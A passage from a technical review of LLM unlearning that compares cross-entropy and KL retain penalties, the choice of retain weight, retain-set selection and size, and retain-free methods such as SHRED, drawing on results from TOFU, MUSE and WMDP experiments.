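Most of the fixed-weight comparisons set the retain weight λ to 1 for both penalties, and the choice of λ affects which penalty looks better. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent (GA) on Llama-2-7B with each penalty at eight weights from 1 to 100, then adjusted every model to keep about the same knowledge of TOFU's retained authors. At λ = 1, the cross-entropy penalty (gradient descent on retained data) removed more of the forget set than KL on all three TOFU tasks. At λ = 10, KL removed more on two tasks and tied on the third.

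### What the number controls

Under AdamW only the ratio of the two loss terms matters, so papers write the same setting in different ways. Dorna and colleagues put a separate coefficient on each term. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, minimise c times the retain loss minus (1 − c) times the prediction loss on the forget set. Dividing by 1 − c gives

λ = c / (1 − c)

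so their c = 0.9 is λ = 9, c = 0.5 is λ = 1, and c = 0.1 is λ = 0.11.

A larger λ also slows forgetting, because AdamW doesn't take longer steps when the retain gradient gets stronger. Suppose every step has the same length and the two gradients are equally long and at right angles. The share of the step that points along the forget gradient is then 1/√(1 + λ²), which is 0.71 at λ = 1, 0.45 at λ = 2, 0.20 at λ = 5 and 0.05 at λ = 20. Two runs with the same number of epochs but different weights therefore differ in how far forgetting has progressed, as well as in how well they protect the rest. Under plain gradient descent, a larger λ would lengthen the step without changing the forget gradient's contribution.

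Whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens can change the effective retain weight λ more than tuning does. NPO uses a sum over the tokens of each answer. If the retain loss is an average over tokens, and a typical answer has 50 of them, then λ = 1 is equivalent to λ = 0.02 with both terms summed, and λ = 20 is equivalent to 0.4.

Published formulas often leave it unclear whether a loss is summed or averaged. Wang and colleagues write their KL penalty as a sum over the positions in an answer but describe it as an average. Dorna and colleagues note that the TOFU and MUSE implementations of NPO use different formulations.

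### The NPO sweep

Zhang and colleagues varied the cross-entropy weight from 0 to 5 for NPO on TOFU's 10% task. Utility rose steadily with the weight. Forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2, then fell.

The rise surprised them, and they explain it with the conjecture about answer templates described earlier. They suggest that forget quality falls at higher weights because the NPO term becomes relatively small. The calculation above supports this because, under its assumptions, raising λ from 2 to 5 cuts the forget share of each step from 0.45 to 0.20.

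Larger forget sets needed larger retain weights. With a weight of 1 for the NPO term, Zhang and colleagues used a retain weight of 5 to forget 50% of the authors and 12 to forget 90%. Both runs kept utility above 0.55 and exceeded the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, which the default weight had missed on the 50% task.

The ratio of retained to forgotten authors falls from 9 on the 10% task to 1 on the 50% task and 0.11 on the 90% task, but the weights that worked went up, which suggests that λ should not simply reflect how much data there is of each kind. Training length is a more likely reason for the increase. An epoch is one pass over the forget set, so at a batch size of 32, ten epochs take about 125 steps on the 10% task and 1,125 on the 90% task, giving the model nine times as many steps in which to drift.

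Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality for forget sets above 10% on the 400 questions of the standard 10% task, because only those had the paraphrased and wrong answers needed to compute it. The results on the 50% and 90% tasks are therefore partly extrapolations. The sweep covers only cross-entropy, so it doesn't show whether KL has a similar peak, or where.

### Unlearning with control

Sweeping the retain weight produces models that differ in both forgetting and retention, and often none is best at both. Wang and colleagues therefore equalise the models' retention after training and compare only how much of the forget set remains in each model, a procedure they call *unlearning with control*.

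Wang and colleagues measure both sets by *extraction strength*. For a question and answer the model was trained on, k is the fewest opening tokens of the answer that the model must see, along with the question, to complete the rest exactly. Extraction strength is 1 − k/n, where n is the answer's length in tokens. A model that needs 10 tokens of a 50-token answer scores 0.8, and one that needs nearly the whole answer scores close to 0. They chose this measure from five candidates because its scores changed most predictably when they attacked the unlearned models, for example by retraining them on the forget set for one epoch or by reading answers out of their middle layers.

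To equalise retention, they average the weights of the original and unlearned models:

blended weights = (1 − α) · original weights + α · unlearned weights

The blend is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned model at α = 1. The α chosen is the largest at which the blend keeps at least 90% of the original's extraction strength on retained authors (95% for the smaller Phi-1.5), measured on 400 retained questions left out of unlearning. The method's score is that blend's extraction strength on the forget set, and lower is better.

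If a method damages the model badly, α has to be small, and the blended model regains much of what the method removed. For example, GA with no retain term brought extraction strength to zero on both the forget and retain sets in the 5% task with Llama-2-7B. After blending, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.70, not far below the original model's 0.77.

The table gives the scores for GA with each penalty on Llama-2-7B.

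| λ | 1% task, cross-entropy | 1% task, KL | 5% task, cross-entropy | 5% task, KL | 10% task, cross-entropy | 10% task, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
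| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Wang and colleagues recommend a single weight for each method across all tasks: λ = 2 for GA with cross-entropy, λ = 10 for GA with KL, and λ = 20 for NPO, which they pair with KL. Neither penalty is consistently better at those weights. KL leaves an extraction strength of 0.095 on the 5% task, against 0.339 for cross-entropy, but 0.279 on the 10% task, against 0.098. Across twelve comparisons, which also cover Phi-1.5 and, for both models, paraphrased answers, KL leaves less of the forget set in seven and cross-entropy in five.

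Even these differences are not very reliable. KL's large lead on the 5% task comes from using λ = 2 for every task, since cross-entropy scores 0.09 on that task at λ = 4. Cross-entropy's lead on the 10% task rests on one run at λ = 2, and the runs at the neighbouring values of λ score 0.29 and 0.32. KL's score on the 5% task changes from 0.54 to 0.10 when λ goes from 7 to 10. Each score seems to come from one training run, and scores at neighbouring values of λ can differ by more than the scores of the two penalties do.

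The clearest pattern is at the high end, where λ = 100. There, cross-entropy leaves the forget set almost intact on all three tasks, while KL still removes about half of it or more. The toy model of drift roughly predicted this, since only cross-entropy could block forgetting from the first step. But a difference in scale could produce the same pattern. If the KL term is several times smaller than the cross-entropy term at the same drift, its columns are the cross-entropy columns shifted down a few rows.

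Tuning also helped NPO. With a KL weight of 1, the value Wang and colleagues attribute to the NPO paper, it scored 0.61 on both the 5% and 10% tasks, meaning the model had barely unlearned. With a weight of 20, the scores were 0.11 and 0.37. The higher retain weight increased forgetting here, probably because a less damaged model needs less blending with the original. Comparisons that weight NPO and its KL penalty equally may therefore understate how well the two work together.

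Retention is also only roughly equal after blending. It ranges from 0.70 to 0.83 across the Llama-2-7B runs in the table, although the threshold should have kept it above 0.745. This may be because the published search procedure outputs the last blend it tried, even if that blend failed the threshold.

Other settings matter as much as λ. With the KL weight fixed at 10, tuning the number of epochs lowered the 5% score from 0.095 to 0.023. Raising the softmax temperature in the forget loss, which makes predictions less sharp during unlearning, lowered the 10% score from 0.279 to 0.073, though retention fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues tried these changes only with KL, so their results don't show whether cross-entropy would have improved as much.

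Dorna and colleagues object that the procedure measures both forgetting and retention by extraction strength alone. Extraction strength can't fall below zero, so it can't distinguish a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set from one that gives the forget text an abnormally low probability. It also doesn't measure whether the model still answers the forget questions fluently. The objection is fair, and it affects the choice of λ because a low weight tends to cause over-unlearning, which forget quality penalises and extraction strength does not.

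### Tuning inside OpenUnlearning

*OpenUnlearning*, the software and benchmark by Dorna and colleagues, gives each method a similar amount of tuning. It uses eight methods to unlearn 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama-3.2-1B, and allocates 27 trials to each method. For NPO, the trials combine three learning rates, three retain weights (1, 2 and 5) and three values of β. For gradient difference, the listed grid has five learning rates and four retain weights (1, 2, 5 and 10), which makes only 20 combinations.

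They judge the results on three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Memorisation* combines extraction strength with three other measures of what the model still knows about the forgotten authors. They invert it, so a high score means the model knows less.
- *Privacy* compares four membership inference attacks on the unlearned model with the same attacks on a retrained one.
- *Utility* combines TOFU's utility score with the fluency of answers to forget questions.

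The final ranking uses the harmonic mean of the memorisation, utility and privacy scores. Each method is tuned only on memorisation and utility, however, because a developer normally has no retrained model to measure privacy against. This makes the tuning realistic, but it also means that the tuning target differs from the ranking target. The effect on gradient difference, the only method here that uses gradient ascent, is extreme.

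| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Mean of all three | Mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO with cross-entropy | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Gradient difference ranks first of the eight methods without privacy and last with it. SimNPO ranks first with privacy and sixth without.

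The retrained model has a memorisation score of 0.31 and a utility of 0.99, so the harmonic mean of the two, leaving out privacy, would be about 0.47. Gradient difference scores almost twice as much, even though the retrained model is the one it should imitate. A developer who tunes λ on this target will tend to choose a weight that is too low, because the score keeps improving as the model moves past the retrained model into over-unlearning. Dorna and colleagues recognise that the selection metric can change the ranking considerably, but leave open how to choose it. A partial fix would be to reward forgetting only up to a level that is plausible for a model that has never seen the text. A developer could estimate that level from questions about other unseen authors.

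*OpenUnlearning* can't settle the comparison between the two penalties, because every method in it with a weighted retain term uses cross-entropy.

### Letting the weight change at every step

Jin and colleagues avoid choosing λ by resetting it at each step. Their method, *normalised gradient difference* (NGDiff), scales the forget and retain gradients to the same length before adding them. With g_f for the gradient of the forget loss and g_r for the gradient of the retain loss, the update direction is

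g_f / |g_f| + g_r / |g_r|

Multiplying by |g_f| turns this into the usual weighted sum, with λ = |g_f| / |g_r|. If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, λ is 10 for that step.

This prevents a long forget gradient from overwhelming the retain loss. The dot product of the update direction with g_r is |g_r| · (1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two gradients. This product is never negative, so a small enough step doesn't raise the retain loss. The same argument applies to the forget loss. GRU gives the same guarantee for the retain loss with a smaller weight. In the earlier example, where the forget gradient was ten times as long, GRU's weight of 4 leaves the retain loss unchanged, while NGDiff's weight of 10 lowers it.

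The method also sets the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss at the current weights and a short distance on either side of them along the update direction, fits a parabola to the three values, and uses the step length that minimises it. Jin and colleagues estimate that this adds 6.6% to the computation.

Their tests on TOFU's 10% task show why a fixed λ is awkward. Each pair in the table gives the ROUGE overlap between the model's output and the forgotten answers, followed by the overlap with the retained answers. All five models start at about 1.00 on both, and an ideal method would lower the first number while keeping the second high.

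| Model | Gradient difference, λ = 9 | Gradient difference, λ = 1 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81, 0.99 | 0.03, 0.31 | 0.02, 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04, 0.43 | 0.00, 0.31 | 0.02, 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03, 0.38 | 0.00, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.00, 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.01, 1.00 |

With a retain weight of λ = 9, Phi-1.5 keeps most of the answers it was meant to forget, while Falcon-1B loses nearly all of them, although the two models are similar in size and the data are identical. With λ = 1, Llama-2-7B forgets the answers but Mistral-7B doesn't. A weight tuned on one model can therefore fail on another, even on the same task.

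The size of NGDiff's advantage is less certain. For most models, the comparison includes only the fixed weights 0.11, 1 and 9, omitting the range from 2 to 7 where cross-entropy did best in Wang and colleagues' sweep on Llama-2-7B. On Phi-1.5, Jin and colleagues swept the whole range of c, and NGDiff did better than the resulting curve. The comparison with NPO is weaker still, because their NPO baseline has no retain term.

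Part of the gain also comes from the automatic learning rate. On Phi-1.5, NGDiff with a hand-tuned learning rate had a retained overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.31 for λ = 1 at about the same level of forgetting. The automatic rate raised it to 0.75, so normalising the gradients seems to account for most of the improvement, at least on this model.

On MUSE's news articles, NGDiff worked well for the larger models. Llama-2-7B's verbatim memory fell from 0.56 to 0.04, while its utility fell from 0.65 to 0.56. But NGDiff cut the small models' utility to nearly zero, from 0.37 to 0.001 on Phi-1.5 and from 0.39 to 0.03 on Falcon-1B. Gradient difference with λ = 9 left utility at 0.28 on Phi-1.5 and 0.21 on Falcon-1B. Jin and colleagues say that NGDiff still performs well on the small models, which seems inconsistent with these numbers.

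Their theory gives little guidance on which λ to use. They show that, for any fixed c strictly between 0 and 1, a model that minimises the combined loss is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other model is better on one of the two losses without being worse on the other. They note that a model that has memorised everything is also Pareto optimal. The result also requires a minimum to exist, and there may not be one with GA because its loss is unbounded.

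Jin and colleagues use only cross-entropy, and their method, NGDiff, doesn't transfer easily to KL. The KL gradient is zero at the first step, so its normalised direction is undefined. Soon after, the gradient is tiny, and NGDiff would scale it up to match the size of the forget gradient. KL's normally weak penalty on small drift would then become strong.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of the two penalties would give each its own range of weights, wide enough that the best value lies well inside it. For Wang and colleagues' sweep, that means trying weights up to at least 20 for KL and using a finer grid between 1 and 10 for cross-entropy. The test should also vary the learning rate and the number of epochs, since both affect how far the model moves, as λ does. Both penalties should get the same number of trials.

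Varying the retain weight gives each penalty a curve of forgetting against retention, and the better penalty is the one whose curve is better over the range that matters to the developer. Blending model weights takes little compute and allows a comparison at one level of retention, but unlike the curves, it relies on the average of two sets of weights being a sensible model. The forgetting score should also penalise over-unlearning, which requires a retrained model or a good substitute. Experimenters who have a retrained model should use it only for the final scores, because tuning with it would give a retain weight that a developer couldn't have found.

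Repeated runs matter most because the scores vary so much between neighbouring weights. On the 1B-parameter model in *OpenUnlearning*, an experiment takes about 15 minutes on one GPU. Testing two penalties, eight weights, three learning rates and five random seeds would take 240 runs, or about 60 hours. The released software already covers the data, the metrics and the cross-entropy penalty.

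## Which retained data to use, and how much

The retain weight sets the strength of the penalty, which is computed only on text the developer chooses. Candidate texts differ in how close they are to the forget set. *Close neighbours* share its subject or are directly linked to it, such as questions about the home town of a person the model should forget. Text *from the same distribution* comes from the same source but covers other subjects, such as other articles from the same newspaper. *General text*, such as a sample of Wikipedia, has no particular connection to the forget set.

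Each benchmark has a standard choice.

| Benchmark | Text to forget | Usual retain set | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of the invented authors | Questions about the other invented authors | Same distribution |
| MUSE, news | BBC articles | Other BBC articles | Same distribution |
| MUSE, books | The Harry Potter novels | A fan wiki about the novels | Close neighbours |
| WMDP | Documents on biosecurity and cybersecurity | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles | General |

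The categories overlap, because TOFU's retained authors share a profession with the forgotten ones and so are also loosely neighbours. But Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) point out in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* that TOFU has no retain questions about the people and places directly linked to a forgotten author. A real removal request would involve many of these.

### What general text leaves unprotected

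Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *RA²* that a model trained with general retain text can pass a general test and still fail on prompts close to the forgotten subject. They unlearned WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity documents from Zephyr-7B, using WikiText as the retain set, and then asked the model MMLU questions both alone and after a WMDP question. The correct answer to each MMLU question is the same in both cases.

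| Method | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient difference | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU, the WMDP paper's own method | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 42.2 |

The multiple-choice accuracy of models unlearned with gradient difference or RMU falls almost to the chance level of 25% when a hazardous question comes first. Multiple-choice accuracy can also understate the damage to a model. When Ling and colleagues inserted hazardous terms into the MMLU questions, a model unlearned with gradient difference still chose the right answer 47% of the time. When the same model wrote out its answers to 500 of these questions, every output was empty, very short or highly repetitive.

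The retain text can't be the whole explanation, because RA² also used WikiText and did much better. RA² differs from RMU mainly in how it treats forget text. It moves the model's internal activations on that text towards activations that occur on retain text, while RMU steers them in a random direction. Still, WikiText gave neither gradient difference nor RMU much protection where the two subjects overlapped.

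### Neighbours in subject and neighbours in wording

Researchers have usually assumed that unlearning does the most damage to facts on related subjects. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested this on ten famous people and on TOFU's 1% task. For the famous people, they compared three groups of questions:

- questions about others in the same profession, such as Mark Twain if the model should forget J. K. Rowling
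- questions about close associates, such as Emma Watson
- questions about unrelated people, worded like the forget questions, such as when Nelson Mandela was born

Questions with similar wording were found by replacing names and dates with placeholders and counting the fewest edits needed to turn one question into another. The similarity is one minus the ratio of that count to the length of the longer question. Only questions that the model could answer before unlearning were kept.

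Performance dropped most on the similarly worded questions, and the drop was larger still when those questions also covered a related subject. Using the similarly worded questions as the retain set preserved performance on them and worked as well as or better than the other retain sets on the remaining questions.

A likely reason is that lowering the probability of Rowling's birthday also lowers the probability of any date after a question of that form. This fits Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates of answers while NPO removes the facts. If so, WikiText is a poor choice of retained data for a model that people will mostly use by asking questions, because encyclopedia paragraphs contain hardly any questions. TOFU's retain set has an advantage because it consists of questions in the same style as the forget set.

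Bushipaka and colleagues compared retain sets that differed in subject rather than wording, and their results are less clear. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the data, then unlearned 98 questions about 20 little-known people from Wikipedia. One retain set had 364 questions about people and places directly linked to those 20 people. Another had 1,144 questions about others in the same profession. Both also included 293 general-knowledge questions.

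Gradient difference and NPO both made the model forget more when the retained data were the direct links, but preserved more of its other knowledge when they were the same-profession set. The gap was large for gradient difference. With the direct links, ten of the 20 people had retention scores below 0.20, compared with an average of 0.73 before unlearning.

A balanced mixture of the two sets did no better on average at forgetting or retention. Bushipaka and colleagues still recommend a diverse retain set, but the support for this is partial. With NPO and DPO, retention for individual people was lowest with the direct links and rose gradually with the same-profession set and then the mixture.

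The comparison also varies training length along with the kind of neighbour. Each epoch lasted until the model had seen every retain question, with the 98 forget questions repeating as needed. The same-profession set has more than twice as many questions as the direct-link set, so its runs were more than twice as long.

### Crossing penalties with data in a pre-trained model

*Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early experiment that tested both penalties with each of two kinds of retain data. The researchers wanted to make a model unlearn text from its original training data rather than from later fine-tuning. They used Yi-6B because its developers were the only ones who agreed to share samples of their training data. The forget sets were 500 arXiv papers, 2,000 GitHub code files and 100 books, which they split into passages of up to 4,096 tokens.

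One study paired gradient ascent with cross-entropy and with KL, each on general training data and on *in-distribution* data, meaning text from the same domain as the forget set. The researchers couldn't retrain the model, so they estimated a retrained model's perplexity on the forget set from the original model's perplexity on newer documents of the same type. They then adjusted each method's learning rate until the unlearned model's perplexity on the forget set was close to that estimate.

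The papers were a poor test because the original model's perplexity was almost the same on the forget papers (3.65) as on unseen ones (3.69), which left almost nothing to forget. The gap was larger for code (2.40 against 3.42) and books (7.62 against 10.11). The table gives accuracy on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and the average of HumanEval and three other tests of general ability.

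| Method | HumanEval after forgetting code | Average after forgetting code | Average after forgetting books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 14.6 | 45.4 | 44.9 |
| with cross-entropy, in-distribution | 2.4 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| with cross-entropy, general | 14.6 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| with KL, in-distribution | 14.6 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| with KL, general | 14.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

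Most of these differences are too small to matter. HumanEval has 164 problems, so scores of 14.0 and 14.6 differ by one problem. The exception is cross-entropy on other code files, which reduced the number of problems the model solved from 27 to four.

Yet gradient ascent with in-distribution cross-entropy also tolerated poor hyperparameters best. When the researchers varied the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and the number of steps from 1 to 32 on the code task, every other method's perplexity rose sharply at the high end, on both the forget set and general text, while this pairing stayed stable. They presented this as a main finding and recommended the pairing for its robustness, although they had tested it only on code.

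Both results may have the same cause. Learning to predict some code files lowers the loss on code in general, including the files the model should forget. In-distribution cross-entropy therefore works against gradient ascent, which makes it hard to raise the loss too far by accident. It also means that reaching the target perplexity takes a higher learning rate or more steps, which could damage the model more. The study doesn't list the learning rates it used, so this explanation is a guess.

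The original model's perplexity on a general sample of its training data was 9.24. After the code task, it was 9.00 with a cross-entropy penalty on general data and 9.31 with a KL penalty. Cross-entropy had further trained the model to predict that kind of text, while KL kept its perplexity about the same.

### How many examples

Retain sets vary widely in size. *Opt-Out* (2024) introduces a dataset for forgetting 20 real people and other entities, with 15,651 forget samples and 90,954 retain samples from the Wikipedia pages of 144 neighbouring entities. Ling and colleagues cut their WikiText sample from 500 passages to 25 and found that MMLU scores hardly changed.

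| WikiText passages | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 41.8 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 50.1 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 51.8 |

Each run showed the model the same total number of passages, counting repeats, so a run with 25 passages repeated each one twenty times as often as a run with 500. Among these runs, MMLU was lowest with 250 passages, which suggests that chance or the choice of passages matters more than their number. The retain term was essential, since MMLU fell to 26.8 without it.

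The apparent improvement in the last column may be misleading, because Ling and colleagues don't report how much hazardous knowledge these models kept, and a model that has forgotten less also does better on questions that follow a WMDP question. In another of their experiments, a change to the forget side raised that score from 43.0 to 49.5 and accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 29.3 to 41.2.

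The experiment also tests RA² rather than either of the two penalties. RA² penalises changes from the original model's internal activations on retain text. Like the KL penalty, it uses the original model's own behaviour as the target, so repeating a passage can't teach the model anything new. With cross-entropy, a model trained repeatedly on 25 passages would probably start to memorise them. The finding that 25 passages are enough is therefore more likely to hold for KL than for cross-entropy, though nobody seems to have checked.

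In many experiments, unlearning uses only part of the retain set. TOFU's standard procedure draws one retain example for each forget example, for five epochs. It therefore uses at most 200 of the 3,960 retain questions on the 1% task, 1,000 of 3,800 on the 5% task, and 2,000 of 3,600 on the 10% task.

Bushipaka and colleagues argue against this one-to-one sampling. With four epochs, it preserved utility but produced almost no forgetting, whereas cycling through all 1,801 retain questions produced much more forgetting. But cycling also repeats each forget question about 18 times per epoch. Over four epochs, that makes roughly 7,200 forget-question presentations, compared with 392 under one-to-one sampling.

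DPO with one-to-one sampling scored 0.79 on forgetting and 0.78 on retention after 100 epochs (9,800 presentations), compared with 0.30 and 0.73 for the original model. The problem with one-to-one sampling therefore seems to be mostly that the runs were too short.

They also tried pairing each forget question only with retain questions about the same person. Compared with plain cycling, this raised DPO's forgetting score by 12% at about the same retention, and it helped NPO slightly.

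### Choosing examples by their gradients

A developer who can afford only a small retain set has to choose it well. A removal request may also come with nothing more than a few examples of unwanted output, so the developer has to find both the forget set and the retain set in a large mixed corpus. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, do this with gradients:

1. Average the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss over the unwanted outputs. Call the result g, the forget direction.
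2. Set aside the texts whose own gradients align best with g, and pick the forget set from them.
3. For each remaining text, subtract the part of its gradient that lies along g.
4. Group the remainders into clusters, and from each cluster pick a few texts whose combined remainders best approximate the cluster's average.

The GRACE experiments placed 100 Harry Potter samples among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones. They then ran gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU on the selected data with two families of models. GRACE improved utility in most settings at about the same level of forgetting. Its gains over RASLIK, the selection method from *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026), were especially consistent.

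RASLIK picks as retain data the texts whose gradients point most nearly opposite to g. A short calculation shows what this does. Let h be the gradient of the prediction loss on a retain text. A step of gradient ascent with size η moves the weights by η · g, so the loss on the retain text changes by about

η · (g · h)

Forgetting worsens the model's predictions on the retain text if g · h is positive and improves them if it is negative. RASLIK selects the texts with the most negative values, which need the least protection. Training on them moves the weights in roughly the direction of g, which helps the model forget but does little to protect the neighbours at risk.

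GRACE only partly fixes this. Its ranking leaves out the component of each gradient along g, so it neither favours nor avoids the texts that forgetting damages most. Chang and Lee's results suggest that those texts make the best retain set. A useful experiment would compare a retain set that has large positive values of g · h with one that GRACE selects. The first would protect more but also slow forgetting more, so the experiment would have to cover several retain weights.

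### What no retain set covers

However carefully a developer chooses the retain set, it is a small sample of what the model knows. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, make this objection about their own method, which builds its retain set from neighbours of the forget set plus WikiText. The method's mathematics makes the gap easy to see. It inserts a matrix into some of the model's layers and edits only that matrix. Let E be the edit and H a matrix whose columns are the model's internal activations on the retain text. The edit changes those activations by E · H, and the method restricts E so that

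size of E · H ≤ √γ × size of E

where γ is a small threshold that the developer sets. This keeps the retain text safe, but it says nothing about an activation that the columns of H don't represent. When Wang, Liu and colleagues made the edits larger by weakening a separate penalty on their size, utility fell. They attribute this to edits in directions that the retain text hadn't constrained.

Neither cross-entropy nor KL on retained data reliably protects knowledge that the data doesn't cover. After an unlearning run by Ji and colleagues, the model could still give Aristotle's birthplace but not Geoffrey Hinton's. More data protects more knowledge, but a model has learned far more than any short training run can cover.

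Collecting the data also takes time. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 6,594 retain examples across four benchmarks, 3,800 of them for TOFU, and argues that gathering enough good examples delays removal too much for services that must respond in real time. Its own method uses no retain set. Sets this small add little computation, so the delay would come mainly from finding and checking the examples.

### Doing without a retain set

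*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the claim that unlearning needs a retain set. Its method trains only on the forget set and relies on the observation that most of a passage isn't secret. In a sentence that gives someone's date of birth, "was born on" is ordinary English, and only the name and the date carry information the model should lose.

SHRED first runs the original model over the forget text and records its next-token distribution at every position. It marks the half of the positions where the actual next token had the lowest probability as positions to forget, since names, dates and events tend to be harder to predict than grammar, and uses the rest as anchors.

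At each position to be forgotten, SHRED removes the actual token from the original model's distribution and rescales the rest. If the original model gave 0.6 to the true token and 0.3 and 0.1 to two others, the new target is 0, 0.75 and 0.25. To make the model forget paraphrases too, a second version also removes the other most likely tokens. At the anchors, the target is the original distribution, cut down to its most likely tokens. Training minimises the KL divergence from these targets at all positions.

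SHRED therefore uses a retain penalty but no retain data. Its loss at the anchors is in effect the KL-to-original penalty, computed on the forget text. Cross-entropy wouldn't work here, because training the model on the actual words of the forget text would reinforce them. Hu and colleagues got a worse trade-off when they marked every position for forgetting, leaving no anchors, than when they marked 50% to 75% of positions.

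The table puts SHRED beside the original and retrained models, with all scores as percentages.

| Measure | Original | Retrained | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, verbatim memory | 58.4 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| MUSE news, retained knowledge | 55.2 | 55.0 | 38.9 |
| MUSE books, knowledge memory | 59.4 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| MUSE books, retained knowledge | 66.9 | 74.5 | 51.9 |
| TOFU, probability of right answers about retained authors | 99 | 99 | 74 |

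The forgetting is close to the retrained model's, but performance on the neighbours is worse. On TOFU, overall utility still rose above the retrained model's (0.66 against 0.61), because SHRED gave more probability to right answers about real authors and world facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that memorising the invented authors had crowded out this knowledge. A developer who cares about the retained authors would still count the drop from 99 to 74 as damage.

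Hu and colleagues claim that their method, SHRED, achieves a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than methods with a retain set on all four of their benchmarks, but the comparisons don't fully support this. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, one baseline with a retain set forgot slightly more than SHRED (a memory score of 26.5 against 27.7) and kept more utility (58.2 against 56.5).

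On MUSE books, Hu and colleagues compare SHRED with gradient difference and NPO baselines, which they describe as new runs with a cross-entropy penalty. But the knowledge and utility scores they list for these baselines match, to three digits, the MUSE paper's scores for GA and NPO with KL, so it is unclear which penalty SHRED beat. Abitante and colleagues tuned the retain weight and kept utility between 60.1 and 68.7 on the same task, well above SHRED's 51.9, though their models may have forgotten less.

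One of Hu and colleagues' sample answers also shows a limit of removing tokens one at a time. Asked for the birth date of a fictional author born on June 9, 1951, the SHRED model gave March 25, 1951. They count this as a plausible made-up answer, but the year is right. The retrained model gave a date in 1971.

SHRED also can't remove a concept that never appears in the forget text. Hu and colleagues note this limitation for WMDP, whose documents don't mention every concept that its questions cover.

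### Whether KL tolerates poorer text

The KL penalty needs inputs but no correct answers, which suggests it should work better than cross-entropy with generic or synthetic retain text. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Suppose a developer asks another language model to write 1,000 retain questions with answers, and 100 of the answers are wrong. Cross-entropy trains the model to repeat the wrong answers. KL uses them only as context, so they may be less useful than correct answers, but they don't teach the errors. Similarly, KL doesn't teach the model the style of generic text that is written in the wrong style, such as the novels in the BookCorpus baseline by Yao and colleagues.

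KL's advantage over gradient descent should shrink when the original model writes the retained text, because cross-entropy on its samples equals the KL penalty on average, up to a constant. But cross-entropy targets one sampled token at each position instead of the full distribution, so a model trained many times on a small set will learn those particular samples. KL avoids this, so it should need less synthetic text.

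A KL penalty on irrelevant text is harmless but may also be useless. If unlearning damages question answering but leaves the model's predictions on encyclopedia text intact, the KL penalty on WikiText stays near zero and does not counteract the damage. Generic text can also contain some of what the model should forget. A large enough sample of Wikipedia includes articles on viruses, and the KL penalty would preserve the original model's predictions on them.

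The two closest experiments don't favour KL on generic text. In the pre-trained-model study, the two penalties' average test scores with general data differed by at most 0.4 points on all three forget sets. KL was less sensitive to the kind of data on the code task, where switching from general to in-distribution text changed its average by 0.3 points, against 4.1 for cross-entropy. But cross-entropy had trouble there only with the in-distribution code.

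Ling and colleagues ran gradient ascent on WMDP with each penalty, using WikiText as the retained data. Cross-entropy kept more MMLU accuracy (51.2 against 46.1), while KL led to slightly more forgetting, with an average WMDP accuracy of 26.5 against 28.5. NPO with KL kept MMLU accuracy at 58.5 but barely lowered WMDP accuracy, from about 53.9 in the original model to 52.8. The comparison used only one setting for each penalty, so the differences could come from the retain weights. Both experiments used human-written text, so neither tested synthetic text.

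## Carrying settings between privacy, copyright and hazardous-knowledge tasks

A developer who has found settings that work for one removal request will want to reuse them for the next. Finding a good retain weight takes several training runs, and the same developer may have to deal with a privacy request, a publisher's complaint and a list of dangerous topics. Reusing the settings would be safe if four things held:

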